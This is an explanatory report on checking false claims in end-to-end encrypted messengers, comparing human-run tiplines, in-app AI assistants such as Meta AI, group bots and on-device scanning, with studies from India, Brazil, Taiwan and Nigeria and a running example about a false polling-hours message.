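# AI assistants in encrypted messengers as fact-checkers and as privacy risks

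## How encrypted chats work and where a checker could sit

End-to-end encryption allows only the sender's and recipients' devices to read a message, not the company that carries it. Many of the most widely used messaging apps now apply it by default. The best known, WhatsApp, reports three billion users.

False claims spread through encrypted chats as they do elsewhere, but the company running the app cannot see them, so it cannot label or remove them as it might on a public social network. Operators have begun to build AI chatbots into these apps. A chatbot that checks claims for users seems to offer a way around this problem, but it also gives one more party access to private messages. Misinformation researchers and defenders of encryption disagree about whether the fact-checking is worth the privacy risk.

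### One forwarded message

Suppose a woman forwards her brother a photo of a locked school gate with the caption "Polling stations close at noon tomorrow", when they actually close at eight in the evening.

The photograph and caption are readable data on her phone. The app encrypts them before sending them, using keys that only her phone and her brother's phone hold. According to WhatsApp's *About end-to-end encryption*, these keys change with every message. The servers receive the encrypted data and the information they need to deliver it. Under WhatsApp's (2026) privacy policy for European users, which took effect in July, the servers delete a message once they have delivered it and hold an undelivered one, still encrypted, for up to 30 days. They also keep encrypted photographs and videos for up to 30 days, partly because recipients often forward them. Her brother's phone then decrypts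 the message, and he sees the gate and the caption.

So readable copies exist on the two phones and nowhere between them. The brother can take a screenshot, forward the picture or report it to WhatsApp, which then receives what he hands over. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the chat but doesn't limit what the people in it do with the messages, and every checking method described below depends on this.

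WhatsApp does see metadata, which is information about a message other than its content. Its policy lists phone numbers, the times messages are sent and received, IP addresses, phone models, battery level and signal strength. WhatsApp also knows which numbers belong to which group, and it can read the group's name, description and picture. It says it keeps no general log of who messages whom, but it can look this up once it has identified abuse, and it sometimes receives legal orders for the information. Metadata can help catch an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute, which is the company's example of probable spam, but it can't be used to check a claim about when polling stations close.

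All this rests largely on the company's own account. Fact Crescendo, in *Meta Is Not Removing End-to-End Encryption From WhatsApp*, slightly overstates the case when it argues that outsiders can verify WhatsApp's encryption because the underlying Signal protocol is open source. Anyone can inspect the protocol, but WhatsApp's app is closed software, and a sound design does not prove that the app follows it. Signal, the messenger the protocol is named after, publishes the complete code of its apps and its server.

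On a public feed, the company holds every post in readable form and decides who sees it. Johansson, Enock and colleagues (2022) sorted the measures that platforms can take there in *How can we combat online misinformation?* A platform can cover a post with a fact-check label, rank it lower, take it out of search results, block it at upload, or ban the account behind it. To do any of this to a false post, the company has to know what the post contains. Ranking and search measures also need a central place where the company can apply them. A private chat gives the company neither readable messages nor such a place. The brother's phone shows messages in the order they arrive, so WhatsApp can't push the false caption down in a ranking.

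A messenger can still limit how messages spread without knowing what they contain. WhatsApp puts a double arrow on messages forwarded many times, to show that they did not start with a close contact, and lets users forward them to only one chat at a time. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that this is possible under encryption because the message carries a hidden counter, which goes up by one with each forward and keeps no record of the author or earlier senders. In a reply that appears in Mozilla Foundation's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions*, WhatsApp reported that heavily forwarded messages fell by over 70% after it tightened the limit in 2020. It also conceded that the limits hold back many harmless messages, because it cannot tell them from harmful ones.

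The counter is also easy to lose. In *Don't Break the Chain*, Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups devoted to politics in Brazil. They found that users could easily get around the forwarding limits, and that 59% of duplicates of content flagged as forwarded many times lacked the flag. This is probably because the counter is attached to the message rather than the picture. If someone saves the photograph of the school gate and sends it as a new message, the count restarts from zero.

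### Which messengers encrypt by default

Signal encrypts every conversation end to end. WhatsApp has done so by default since 2016. Its owner, Meta, began moving personal conversations on Messenger to default end-to-end encryption in 2023 (*Building end-to-end security for Messenger*, Meta, 2023). Apple's iMessage has always used end-to-end encryption.

Google's messaging app had encrypted chats between Android phones for years, but not chats with iPhones (Weber, 2026, *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today*). On 11 May 2026, Apple and Google began adding encryption to chats between iPhones and Android phones, in a beta release that covers RCS, the format that replaces SMS. Apple says in *End-to-end encrypted RCS messaging begins rolling out today in beta* (2026) that encryption will be on by default and switched on over time for new and existing conversations.

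LINE, a messenger popular in Japan, Taiwan and Thailand, has its own encryption protocol called Letter Sealing. It covers supported types of messages, calls and media, according to LY Corporation's *LINE Encryption Report(2025)*. LINE turns it on by default, but in a group of up to 50 people it works only if every member has it on.

Telegram is the big exception. Its ordinary chats use what Telegram's *FAQ for the Technically Inclined* calls client-server encryption, which protects messages on their way to Telegram's servers but lets the company read them there. Only the optional Secret Chats, which are limited to two people, have end-to-end encryption. Telegram groups never have it, as *The Secure Messaging App Conundrum* explains. Meta withdrew the option of end-to-end encrypted direct messages on Instagram on 8 May 2026, saying that very few people used it, and has never offered them on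 Threads. In all these chats without end-to-end encryption, the company running the service could read a false message and label it.

### Four places for a check

Under end-to-end encryption, the only readable copies of a message are on the phones of the people in the chat. A checker needs a readable copy, so any check has to begin with one of those phones. The check itself can happen in four places.

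The reader can forward the message to an outside account, typically a tipline, which replies with a fact-check. The organisation that runs the tipline receives that message but not the rest of the chat.

An in-app assistant, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp, lets the reader check a claim without leaving the app. The question and anything the reader sends with it go to the company that runs the assistant.

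Someone can instead add a group bot, an automated account that reads messages in the group and can reply to them. The bot's operator receives everything the bot can read, which may include messages from members who never wanted a bot there.

Finally, software on the phone can check messages without the user asking, for instance by comparing each picture with a list of known fakes. In the most private design, nothing leaves the phone, but the same software could also report what it finds to the company or to an authority. Inspecting messages on the phone in order to block or report them is usually called client-side scanning, and governments, companies and cryptographers have fought over it for years.

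A WhatsApp tipline may run on a business account, and WhatsApp treats chats with businesses as end-to-end encrypted only if the business handles the messages itself. If the business has Meta store the messages or lets Meta's AI help write the replies, Meta receives the messages too, and the app displays a notice in the chat.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, when someone types "@Meta AI" in a chat and asks a question, that part of the conversation is no longer end-to-end encrypted, and Meta can use it to train its models. The other messages stay encrypted. WhatsApp's "Summarize" feature sends the text of the chat through Meta's servers using a technology that, Meta claims, keeps the company from viewing it. Such designs rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a server's processor meant to hide data even from the server's owner.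 In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are less worried about AI features that run entirely on the phone than about those that need a company's server.

### Requested and automatic checks

A requested check runs when a reader asks about a particular message, for example, if the brother doubts the caption and forwards it to a tipline. An automatic check runs without anyone asking, for example, if his phone compares every incoming picture with a list. A group bot can do either, depending on whether it waits for someone to call it or reads everything that comes in.

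With a requested check, a person in the chat chooses a single message to send to a checker. A reader who believes a message saying the polling stations close at noon has no reason to ask for a check, though he may be the one who most needs it. An automatic check would catch the message anyway, but it would also have to examine everything else he receives. Nearly all of that is likely to be harmless, so even a checker that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the list, and the brother may have no say in it.

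WhatsApp counts client-side scanning among the "bad ideas" it has resisted from governments. On the same page, it assures users that Meta AI is only "on" when someone in the chat messages it.

One person can bring an AI into a chat without the others choosing it, as the friend did with Meta AI in EFF's example. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting disables some of the AI features for a whole chat, but it is off by default, and any member can change it unless a group administrator has locked the group's settings. One-to-one chats have no such lock, but changing the setting there produces a visible notice.

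Requested checks often leak more than automatic ones. An automatic check can run entirely on the phone, but a requested check by tipline or Meta AI always sends the message to someone else. A person who mainly fears that companies will collect private messages might reasonably prefer automatic checks, while a person who objects to software inspecting messages uninvited will reject them even if nothing leaves the phone.

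### How a phone can recognise a known picture

An automatic check on the phone needs a quick way to recognize pictures that fact-checkers have already reviewed. The usual tool is a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. Comparing files exactly would fail because messengers recompress pictures and users crop and resize them, which changes the file.

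One simple method shrinks the picture to a small grid, measures the brightness of each square, and takes the average. Squares brighter than the average get a 1 and the others get a 0. The example below uses an invented grid of nine squares, with brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

| Picture | Brightness, row by row | Average | Fingerprint | Digits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
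| School gate, original | 200 190 60 / 180 90 50 / 70 40 30 | 101 | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| Same picture, recompressed | 196 193 64 / 176 94 47 / 73 38 33 | 102 | 110 100 000 | 0 |
| Same picture, white strip added at the bottom | 200 190 60 / 180 90 50 / 150 140 145 | 134 | 110 100 111 | 3 |
| A different picture | 40 60 210 / 50 80 190 / 45 200 180 | 117 | 001 001 011 | 7 |

Recompression altered every brightness value but did not change the fingerprint. The white strip changed three of the nine digits, so the phone would recognise that copy only if its threshold allowed three differences. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated, similar-looking pictures. Real systems use longer fingerprints, commonly 64 or 256 digits, which make accidental matches much rarer, though the trade-off remains.

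A match means only that the picture resembles one on the list. The photograph of the school gate may be genuine, taken on a Sunday, and only the caption false. If the caption is sent as separate text, the fingerprint is the same whether the caption is true or false. A perceptual hash also cannot detect a new fake, because the fake is not on any list yet.

### Five views and four questions

People hold roughly five positions on whether and how to check private chats for false claims. Supporters of tiplines want human fact-checkers to answer the messages that readers choose to forward. Others favor AI assistants that answer when asked, which can respond in seconds at any hour. A third group wants automatic checks on the phone, because most readers never ask. A fourth would check where a picture or message came from and how someone made or edited it, rather than whether it is true. The fifth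 group opposes all inspection and believes private messages should stay private even from software on the user's own phone.

These camps disagree about whether an assistant can read a message without breaking encryption, how accurate it must be, what people do with its verdicts, and who can correct its mistakes.

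## Tiplines run by human fact-checkers

Supporters of tiplines don't ask for changes to the messenger. A user chooses which message to forward, a trained fact-checker assesses it, and the encryption works as before.

The checkers are also accountable for their verdicts. According to the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), the network's code requires members to disclose their funding, methods and correction policies, and to document each fact-check so that others can repeat it. A reader who thinks a verdict is wrong can see how the checkers reached it and complain to a named organisation. The checkers, in turn, learn from the tips what people are sharing in private chats, which they otherwise have to guess from public sites.

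### From forwarded message to reply

Suppose the brother from the earlier example doubts that polling stations close at noon and sends the picture and caption to a tipline. Schenk (2024), in *Lead Stories Launches Fact Checking Tipline on WhatsApp*, describes how one American tipline works. The user sends any message to open a menu, picks the option to ask a question or send a tip, types the question and taps "Submit". If the organisation already has a matching fact-check, the user gets it immediately. Otherwise the question goes to the reporters, who reply once they have an answer.

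Lead Stories runs its tipline on Check, open-source software from the technology nonprofit Meedan. Meedan reported in a 2020 case study that such bots also reduce the number of messages that fact-checkers cannot use.

The software can only search for words it can read. The brother's caption arrives as text, but many claims arrive as pictures of text. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) found that over 40% of the images people sent to an Indian tipline in 2019 were newspaper pages or other pictures with writing on them. Character recognition can extract the words from such a picture, and speech recognition can transcribe a voice note, but any mistakes carry over into the search.

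Next comes claim matching, which looks for an existing fact-check that covers the message. For pictures, Kazemi and colleagues used PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, and treated two images as the same if their fingerprints differed in fewer than 31 digits. (They give the fingerprint's length as 64 digits, but PDQ's has 256. With only 64, that threshold would match about a third of all unrelated pictures.)

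Text needs a different method, because people reword claims and translate them. A language model turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software then computes the cosine similarity of two lists a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic.

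| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the brother's message |
|---|---|---|
| Message: "Polling stations close at noon tomorrow" | 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Fact-check: "No, polls do not shut at midday" | 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Fact-check: "No, banks are not closing on Monday" | 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.53 |

Kazemi and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, so the brother would get the fact-check about polls and not the one about banks. A high score only shows that two texts are close in meaning, though. "Polling stations close at eight tomorrow" is true, but it would probably also score high, and a system that relied only on the score would reply with a debunking.

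The model came from an earlier paper, *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking* (2021), which drew on roughly 150,000 fact-checks and on messages from tiplines and public groups. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of its matches that are correct and the share of real matches it finds, was 0.73 overall and averaged 0.85 for English and Hindi. It therefore did worse in the other languages it covered, including Tamil and Telugu.

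If nothing matches, the message goes into a queue for a human to review. The Check software groups similar messages, so staff can see what many people are asking about, and sends the finished fact-check to everyone who asked. This saves a lot of work. In 2019, for example, the tipline received one false claim about Indian voting rules 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages.

### The 2019 general election in India

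PROTO, an Indian social enterprise, ran that tipline from March to June 2019 with Meedan's software and technical help from WhatsApp. It received 157,995 messages, of which 82,676 were unique. Kazemi and colleagues compared these messages with posts from over 5,000 public WhatsApp groups about Indian politics. Anyone with the link can join such a group, so researchers can collect its messages without breaking the encryption.

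Of the images shared more than 100 times in the public groups, 67% also reached the tipline, as did 23% of the text messages shared that often. By comparison, 12 of these 119 popular texts (10%) matched anything Indian fact-checkers had published in that period. Only a quarter of the tipline's image clusters (groups of near-identical pictures) had a match in the public groups, so many of the rest had probably circulated in smaller chats.

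About half of the matching images appeared in a public group before anyone sent them to the tipline, but around 80% of the most-shared tenth reached the tipline first. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that tiplines can find viral content quickly.

In the same study, among images that appeared in both the tipline and public groups, only 38.9% of the public-group shares came after the first tip. For text, the figure was 32%. So even if fact-checkers had answered every tip immediately and everyone had believed them, about six in ten of the image shares would already have happened.

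The data did not include the fact-checks, so the study can't show how many people got an answer. PROTO had promised to check only some of the tips. It ran the tipline during a national election, with press coverage and Facebook advertising, so results from an ordinary month might be quite different. Three of the five researchers held positions at Meedan, whose software they were in effect evaluating, although the paper openly discusses the tipline's weaknesses.

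### Three days for an answer

*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (Shahi and Hale, 2025) studied tiplines run by Ekta, a group of six Indian fact-checking organisations, from March to May 2021, when voting in four states and one territory coincided with the country's second wave of COVID-19. Shahi and Hale had the replies as well as the messages sent to the tiplines. From the text messages that fact-checkers had handled, they kept 580 claims in English, Hindi and Telugu, sent by 451 people.

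On average, fact-checkers published a fact-check 2.92 days after the first request. About 94% of claims got a fact-check within four days, and Telugu claims took about a day longer than English ones. These figures exclude messages the fact-checkers never got to.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False | 105 | 18% |
| Partially false | 33 | 6% |
| True | 58 | 10% |
| Other (out of scope, inconclusive, more information needed) | 384 | 66% |

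Two thirds of the claims got no verdict on whether they were true. Some gave fact-checkers nothing to check, such as a question about the capital of India and a request for "full news of India". Others raised real worries with too little detail, such as a complaint about "hospital's negligence" that named no hospital. Shahi and Hale recommend telling users more clearly what a tipline is for and filtering out irrelevant messages automatically.

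Three days is slow compared with how quickly questions come in. In the 2019 data, half of the requests about a given claim arrived within five hours on average, and 90% within 128 hours. If a fact-check took 2.92 days, or 70 hours, most of those people would get the answer only as a follow-up, perhaps after forwarding the message themselves. The brother, who hears the night before an election that polls close at noon, would get his reply after the election.

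A tipline can respond within seconds to a rumour it has already checked, which is useful because voting hoaxes and fake cures keep coming back. A new claim on election day has to wait for a person to check it.

### Who sends tips

A tipline receives messages only from people who have doubts, know that it exists and make the effort to write. In the 2021 data, 13% of users (59 people) sent about a third of the claims (189 of 580). No user had claims checked by more than one organisation, which Shahi and Hale take to mean that each tipline has its own audience. They also cite a 2024 study of rural India by Seelam and colleagues, whose title quotes the view that fact-checks are "for the top 0.1%".

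Meedan's larger-scale figures also suggest that tiplines reach few people. Its Check software powered 58 tiplines in 34 languages and dialects and served 143,631 people in 2025, according to the software's web page, *Check*. That is about 2,500 people per tipline, while WhatsApp has three billion users. The comparison is rough because some tiplines don't use Check, and Check also works on Messenger, Telegram, LINE and Viber, but the gap is too large for either to matter much.

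Tiplines can reach more people when the messenger promotes them. Before Brazil's 2022 election, Meedan and five fact-checking organisations worked with the election authority on a WhatsApp bot that answered questions and took in suspect messages. WhatsApp advertised it heavily, and Johansson and colleagues report that millions of Brazilians used it. The Indian tipline of 2019 had no such notice inside the app. So a messenger could do a good deal to extend the reach of tiplines without reading any messages.

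Neither Indian study could show whether users believed the replies they received. Researchers in South Africa examined that question in a trial that sent people fact-checks over WhatsApp.

### Who pays

Many fact-checkers depend on money from Meta. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meedan, which had for years supplied the technology to most of the programme's partners with WhatsApp tiplines, warned in *Meta divests from information integrity* that many partners would face "an existential crisis". Huang and Varnham O'Regan reported in *Meta Cuts Funding for Fact-Checking on WhatsApp as Elections Loom*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Meta was reducing its payments for checks on WhatsApp itself.

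In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey of 141 organisations, 45.3% lost revenue in 2025 and 38.3% cut full-time staff. Meta's programme provided 34.3% of their income on average, down from 45.5% a year earlier. American government cuts hit many of the same groups, and Meedan's *2025 in retrospect toward information equity together* (2025) describes a heavy toll on its partners. The head of the Taiwan FactCheck Center said its contract with Meta could expire in January 2026, according to the Taipei Times' *Fact-checker ‘in crisis’ as Meta withdraws funding* (2025).

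Most fact-checking organisations have survived so far. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, about 4% fewer than a year earlier. More than 30 stopped in 2025 and 10 started.

The number of tiplines is harder to track. Meedan's *Annual report 2022* counted over 45 organisations with tiplines on Check, and Nyariki (2025), in *Fact-checking leaders discuss opportunities and pitfalls of AI*, reported 48 organisations on the software in September 2025. These figures suggest that the number of organisations has been stable. The 58 tiplines of 2025 are not evidence of a rise, since one organisation can run several. No count for 2026 seems to be public.

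Meedan is moving towards chatbots. In April 2026 it launched Suwali, which lets an organisation answer its audience through an AI chatbot that draws on the organisation's reporting. *Introducing Suwali to the world* (2026) refers to Check in the past tense, as the product that "for a decade" supported Meedan's partners, although Meedan still advertises Check on its website.

### Volunteers, specialists and chatbots

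Taiwan's Cofacts relies on volunteers instead of paid staff. Ballısoy (2026), in *Kalabalık doğrularsa* ("If the crowd verifies"), traces it to a programmer, Johnson Liang, who saw hundreds of messages with the same question fill the control panel of another fact-checking service. A user forwards a message to a bot on LINE, and the message goes into a public database. Volunteers research it and write replies with sources. The bot then notifies the user and sends the stored reply to anyone who later forwards the same message.

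In three months of 2018, Cofacts received more than 46,000 messages and answered 35,180 of them, about three quarters, from stored replies. Anyone can volunteer as an editor. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman of Cornell University compared over 60,000 Cofacts replies with 2,641 professional fact-checks and found that the volunteers were usually faster and about as accurate. They caution that the model grew out of Taiwan's particular conditions and may not work elsewhere. LINE also runs its own tipline through a single official account.

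India's deepfake helpline instead adds specialists. Meta and the Misinformation Combat Alliance, an Indian industry body, announced it shortly before the 2024 general election. Users report suspicious recordings to a WhatsApp chatbot in English, Hindi, Tamil or Telugu, and a Deepfakes Analysis Unit examines them with 11 fact-checking organisations and outside laboratories. Torkington (2024) points out in *Curbing misinformation in India* that the helpline relies on users to suspect a fake, which gets harder as fakes improve. No figures on how well the helpline has worked seem to have been published since.

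Dubawa, a West African fact-checking project of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Nigeria, uses an AI model to write the replies of its WhatsApp chatbot. For *Multi‐Method Analysis of Locally Built Artificial Intelligence Models Designed for Journalists*, Elega, Mohammed and Babatunde (2026) had 15 Nigerian journalists test the chatbot in the summer of 2025. It was the best of the four tools they tried. It replied almost instantly and most of its answers were accurate, but it could give generic answers when a claim was new or phrased in an unfamiliar way. Such messages also slow down a conventional tipline, where the user waits for a person instead of getting a vague answer at once.

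Dubawa's staff still monitor what users ask the bot, so that fact-checkers can investigate claims that are spreading. JournalismAI's *Verify* describes a similar bot from Syrian fact-checkers that passes users to a human when it has no answer. Dubawa is still developing its tools, and in *Fighting fake news with AI*, Ismail (2026) describes its developers in Abuja comparing test results for the next version. But like every tipline on WhatsApp, the bot depends on the company's rules, and in January 2026 WhatsApp barred outside companies' general-purpose chatbots.

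These three projects reflect a disagreement among fact-checkers about how much of their work to hand over to AI. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 73% of respondents expected AI to play a supporting role in their work over the next three years, and 5.8% expected it to take the lead.

### What a tip reveals about other people

The brother, not his sister, chose to send her message to the tipline. The forwarded message doesn't include her name, so the fact-checkers see the picture, the caption and his number. A screenshot of the chat would show her name and whatever else she had written. A voice note contains the speaker's voice, and a photograph may show people who have never heard of the tipline. Kazemi and colleagues list sharing other people's personal information among the risks of tiplines.

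The tip may also reach more people and companies than the sender expects. To protect fact-checkers from disturbing material, Meedan's software used a Google service to detect and cover explicit images, so Google processed pictures too. Dubawa's bot uses OpenAI's models, so users' questions go to OpenAI. Cofacts publishes the message itself.

Fact-checkers can limit the damage to privacy. The organisations in the 2021 study told users how they would use the messages, published fact-checks without personal details, and gave the researchers only anonymous identifiers. These measures protect the sender better than they protect the others in the chat, who were not told how the messages would be used.

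Senders can also abuse a tipline by flooding it with messages or planting false tips to mislead researchers and fact-checkers about what is circulating. Kazemi and colleagues suggest menus and a limit on requests per user, which slow an attacker down but require a little more effort from everyone else.

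## Assistants inside the messenger that answer when asked

If the school-gate message is new to a tipline, a person has to check it, which took almost three days on average during India's 2021 elections. An AI assistant answers within seconds or minutes, even if nobody has checked the claim before. That is soon enough for a hoax about tomorrow's voting hours.

An assistant can also respond to a vague question by asking for details, such as which hospital a rumour is about, whereas a tipline might leave the claim without a verdict. A tipline also needs staff who know the reader's language, while a large language model can answer in dozens of languages, though better in some than in others.

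If the brother writes in a family group that the polls close at eight, he corrects his sister in front of their relatives, and many people would rather let a false message pass. If he asks an assistant privately, he learns the truth and can decide later whether to tell her, but everyone else in the group still believes the polls close at noon. An assistant that answered in the group would reach all of them, but it would embarrass his sister.

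These advantages are worth having only if the answers are usually right.

### What WhatsApp users can do

WhatsApp's assistant, Meta AI, appears in the app as a blue ring that users cannot remove, according to heise online's *WhatsApp function enables AI deactivation in chats*. Users can open a chat with it, or type "@Meta AI" and a question in a group. WhatsApp advertises it for planning trips, editing photos and settling a debate about the best musician of all time, and says some features are not available to everyone.

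WhatsApp users who wanted Meta AI to check a forwarded message used to have to copy it into their chat with the assistant. In 2025, WhatsApp began letting some beta testers forward text, images and videos directly to Meta AI, according to *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.18.8* by WABetaInfo, an independent site that tracks new and unreleased WhatsApp features. WhatsApp then added an "Ask Meta AI" option to the menu of individual incoming messages, first for Android testers and then, in September 2025, for iPhone testers.

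If the brother taps "Ask Meta AI" on the polling caption, a chat with the assistant opens with the caption quoted, and he has to add a question, such as "Is this true?", and press send. Until then Meta AI cannot see the caption, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for iOS 25.26.10.71*. If he forwarded the caption to Meta AI in the ordinary way, the caption itself would be the prompt. Storyboard18's *WhatsApp trials ‘Ask Meta AI’ feature for real-time fact-checking of messages* (2025) described the option as a fact-checking tool and predicted a wider release after testing. WhatsApp does not seem to have announced one since, although a few people with the ordinary version of the app also got the option.

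In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a separate conversation with Meta AI that disappears by default. It runs on Private Processing, a system of sealed servers that Meta says it cannot see into. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026), other companies can still read the questions and answers in their incognito modes. Quartz (2026) reports that Incognito Chat uses a model Meta released the month before, while earlier private features, such as message summaries, ran on smaller models.

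Incognito Chat is an awkward tool for checking a forwarded message. It has no access to the user's other chats, and at launch it accepted only text, so the brother could paste in the caption but couldn't show it the school gate. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, also said it would decline or redirect some kinds of questions. The launch left out India, according to Sachdeva's *WhatsApp Adds Incognito Chat with Meta AI for Private AI Conversations*, although fact-checkers there have done much of the pioneering work on private-chat rumours.

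Side Chat, which WhatsApp began testing in June 2026, is better suited to the job. The user swipes left in a conversation or picks "Ask privately" to open a panel where Meta AI can use the conversation as context. The brother could ask about the caption without copying anything, and the assistant could search the web for the official voting hours. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* reports that only he would see the panel, that it runs on Private Processing, and that the system stores nothing afterwards. Very few users had it at first. TuttoAndroid's *WhatsApp introduce Side Chat* (2026) still described a limited test on 2 July, and no wider release seems to have followed.

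| Way of asking | What the assistant receives | Who can see the exchange | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with Meta AI | What the user sends | The user and Meta | Released |
| "@Meta AI" in a group | The question put to it | Everyone in the group, and Meta | Released |
| "Ask Meta AI" on one message | The quoted message and a question | The user and Meta | In beta since 2025 |
| Incognito Chat | Text the user enters | Only the user, according to Meta | Gradual release from May 2026 |
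| Side Chat | A question and the surrounding conversation | Only the user, according to Meta | Small test from June 2026 |

WhatsApp is still moving the assistant closer to ordinary conversations. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026), some Android testers in November 2026 could create several chats with Meta AI, each with its own name and picture, which appeared in the same list as chats with friends. A small logo marks the AI chats.

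Rival assistants have had to leave WhatsApp. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through a WhatsApp account, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025), but the service ended after 15 January 2026 because WhatsApp had changed its terms. A WhatsApp user who prefers another company's general-purpose assistant now has to copy the message out of the app.

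### Other messengers

Signal has no built-in assistant. Google added a chat with its Gemini assistant to Google Messages in 2024, but without the end-to-end encryption that protects conversations between people. Apple built its assistant, Siri, into the phone rather than into iMessage, and in December 2024 it let Siri pass questions to ChatGPT.

Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, announced in May 2025 that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would come to the app. Musk replied that the two companies had not signed a deal. Telegram does let outside developers run chatbots as bot accounts, which users can message directly or add to groups. On LINE, the best-known fact-checking bot that people add to their groups is Auntie Meiyu.

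### What people ask when an assistant is at hand

Meta does not publish what WhatsApp users ask Meta AI, so researchers have had to use other sources. On the social network X, anyone can tag Grok in a reply and get a public answer. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 of these requests and replies from March to May 2025, the first three months after X introduced the feature.

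Most people turned to Grok because of something they had just read, since 79.8% of the requests were replies in an existing thread. The largest group, 36.6%, asked for information, such as who was in a picture. Another 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, often in as few words as "Is this true?" Debates accounted for 12.5% and jokes for 9.9%. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the requests, and it matched two human annotators imperfectly on a test sample of 500 (balanced accuracy 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5).

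Grok took a median of 2.68 minutes to answer, but requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post in question, later than any other kind of request. Grok still usually answered before the human volunteers who write X's Community Notes. Among posts that people asked Grok about and that eventually received a note rated helpful, 85.7% had a request to Grok before the note appeared. This comparison measures speed, not whether Grok was right.

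The study gives some support to the claim about languages, since more than half of the requests were in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi or Arabic. It gives less support to the idea that people will make a habit of checking, since over three quarters of the users asked Grok only once. But Bobek and colleagues had only three months of data on a new feature, so they cannot tell early experimenting from lasting behaviour.

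X is a poor model of a family chat. A post on X usually comes from a stranger, while the brother's message came from his sister, whom he may trust more and be slower to question. Tagging Grok is also public, so someone who writes "Is this true?" under a politician's post may want to embarrass the politician more than to learn the answer. A private panel would remove that motive. Even in public, though, the answer mostly served the person who asked, since the typical Grok reply had only 44 views. And because the sample starts from requests, it can't show how many people read a false post and never thought to check it, which is the number that matters most for judging an assistant that waits for a question.

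A smaller study comes closer to private messaging. Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *WaLLM*, built a general-purpose chatbot that people could message on WhatsApp like any other contact, before the company barred such chatbots. They studied 96 users recruited through personal networks in Pakistan, Sudan and African communities in the United States, and sampled 360 typed queries from the first three months.

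Health and well-being made up the largest share of queries, at 28%. Requests to verify something made up 12%, or 43 queries. One user asked, "can they put MRNA vaccine in vegetables?", which is the sort of rumour that circulates in forwarded messages. Across the two services, between one in eight and one in six requests was a fact-check. On WhatsApp, people were at least as likely to want advice about their own lives.

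Eltigani and colleagues judged about 9% of the answers unacceptable, meaning wrong, or out of date in a way the user could not recognise. Users let nearly two thirds of these pass without correcting the bot, rephrasing the question or asking for another answer. Most of the unchallenged errors came well into a person's use of the service, so first-day experimenting doesn't explain them. The bot's weak areas included current news and local context, both of which it would need to check a false message about tomorrow's polling hours.

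These percentages depend heavily on eight regular users, who typed 83% of all the questions. The 9% error rate, from a sample of 360, represents only about 32 bad answers. The bot accepted only text, and the study included only English speakers, so the results provide little evidence about pictures, voice notes or other languages.

The WhatsApp users also needed reminding that the bot existed. About twice as many people used it on days when it sent out a popular question as on other days, though the researchers did not choose those days at random. A chat with an outside bot sinks down the list as newer conversations arrive, while an assistant with a permanent button stays visible. This gives WhatsApp's owner an advantage over fact-checkers who depend on users remembering their bots.

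### Auntie Meiyu, a bot in the group

The bot Auntie Meiyu can reach people who would never ask for a fact-check. Once a member invites it into a LINE group, it compares the group's messages with a database of known rumours and draws on replies written by Cofacts volunteers. It posts a correction there only when a message matches.

If the sister had sent her caption to a family group with such a bot, and Cofacts already had an entry on it, every relative would have seen the correction within moments. Nobody would have had to doubt the message or find the courage to contradict her. This may be a relief to a nephew who has spent years arguing with his elders about miracle cures, since he doesn't have to correct them himself when the bot can do it.

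The bot can also be awkward, because it corrects the sister in front of everyone, where a tactful brother might have sent her a private note. It can't distinguish a rumour shared in earnest from one shared as a joke or a warning. Relatives may ask who invited the bot and whose messages that person had in mind. If people get used to its corrections, they may take its silence to mean that a message is true, when it means only that the database has no match.

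A bot that looks for rumours without being asked is a much greater privacy risk than one that answers a single question, because it also has to process the group's birthday greetings, medical news and quarrels. By default, a Telegram bot in a group receives only messages meant for it, such as commands and replies to its own posts, unless its developer turns the limit off or the group makes it an administrator. Under that limit, the bot can't check a rumour until someone asks it to.

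### When one member asks, the others' words go too

The brother may choose to consult an assistant, but doing so sends it his sister's words. WhatsApp acknowledges that Meta receives what "you or others" send to Meta AI. Critics see this as the main flaw in the approach, since the sister relied on an encrypted chat and never agreed to let a company receive her messages.

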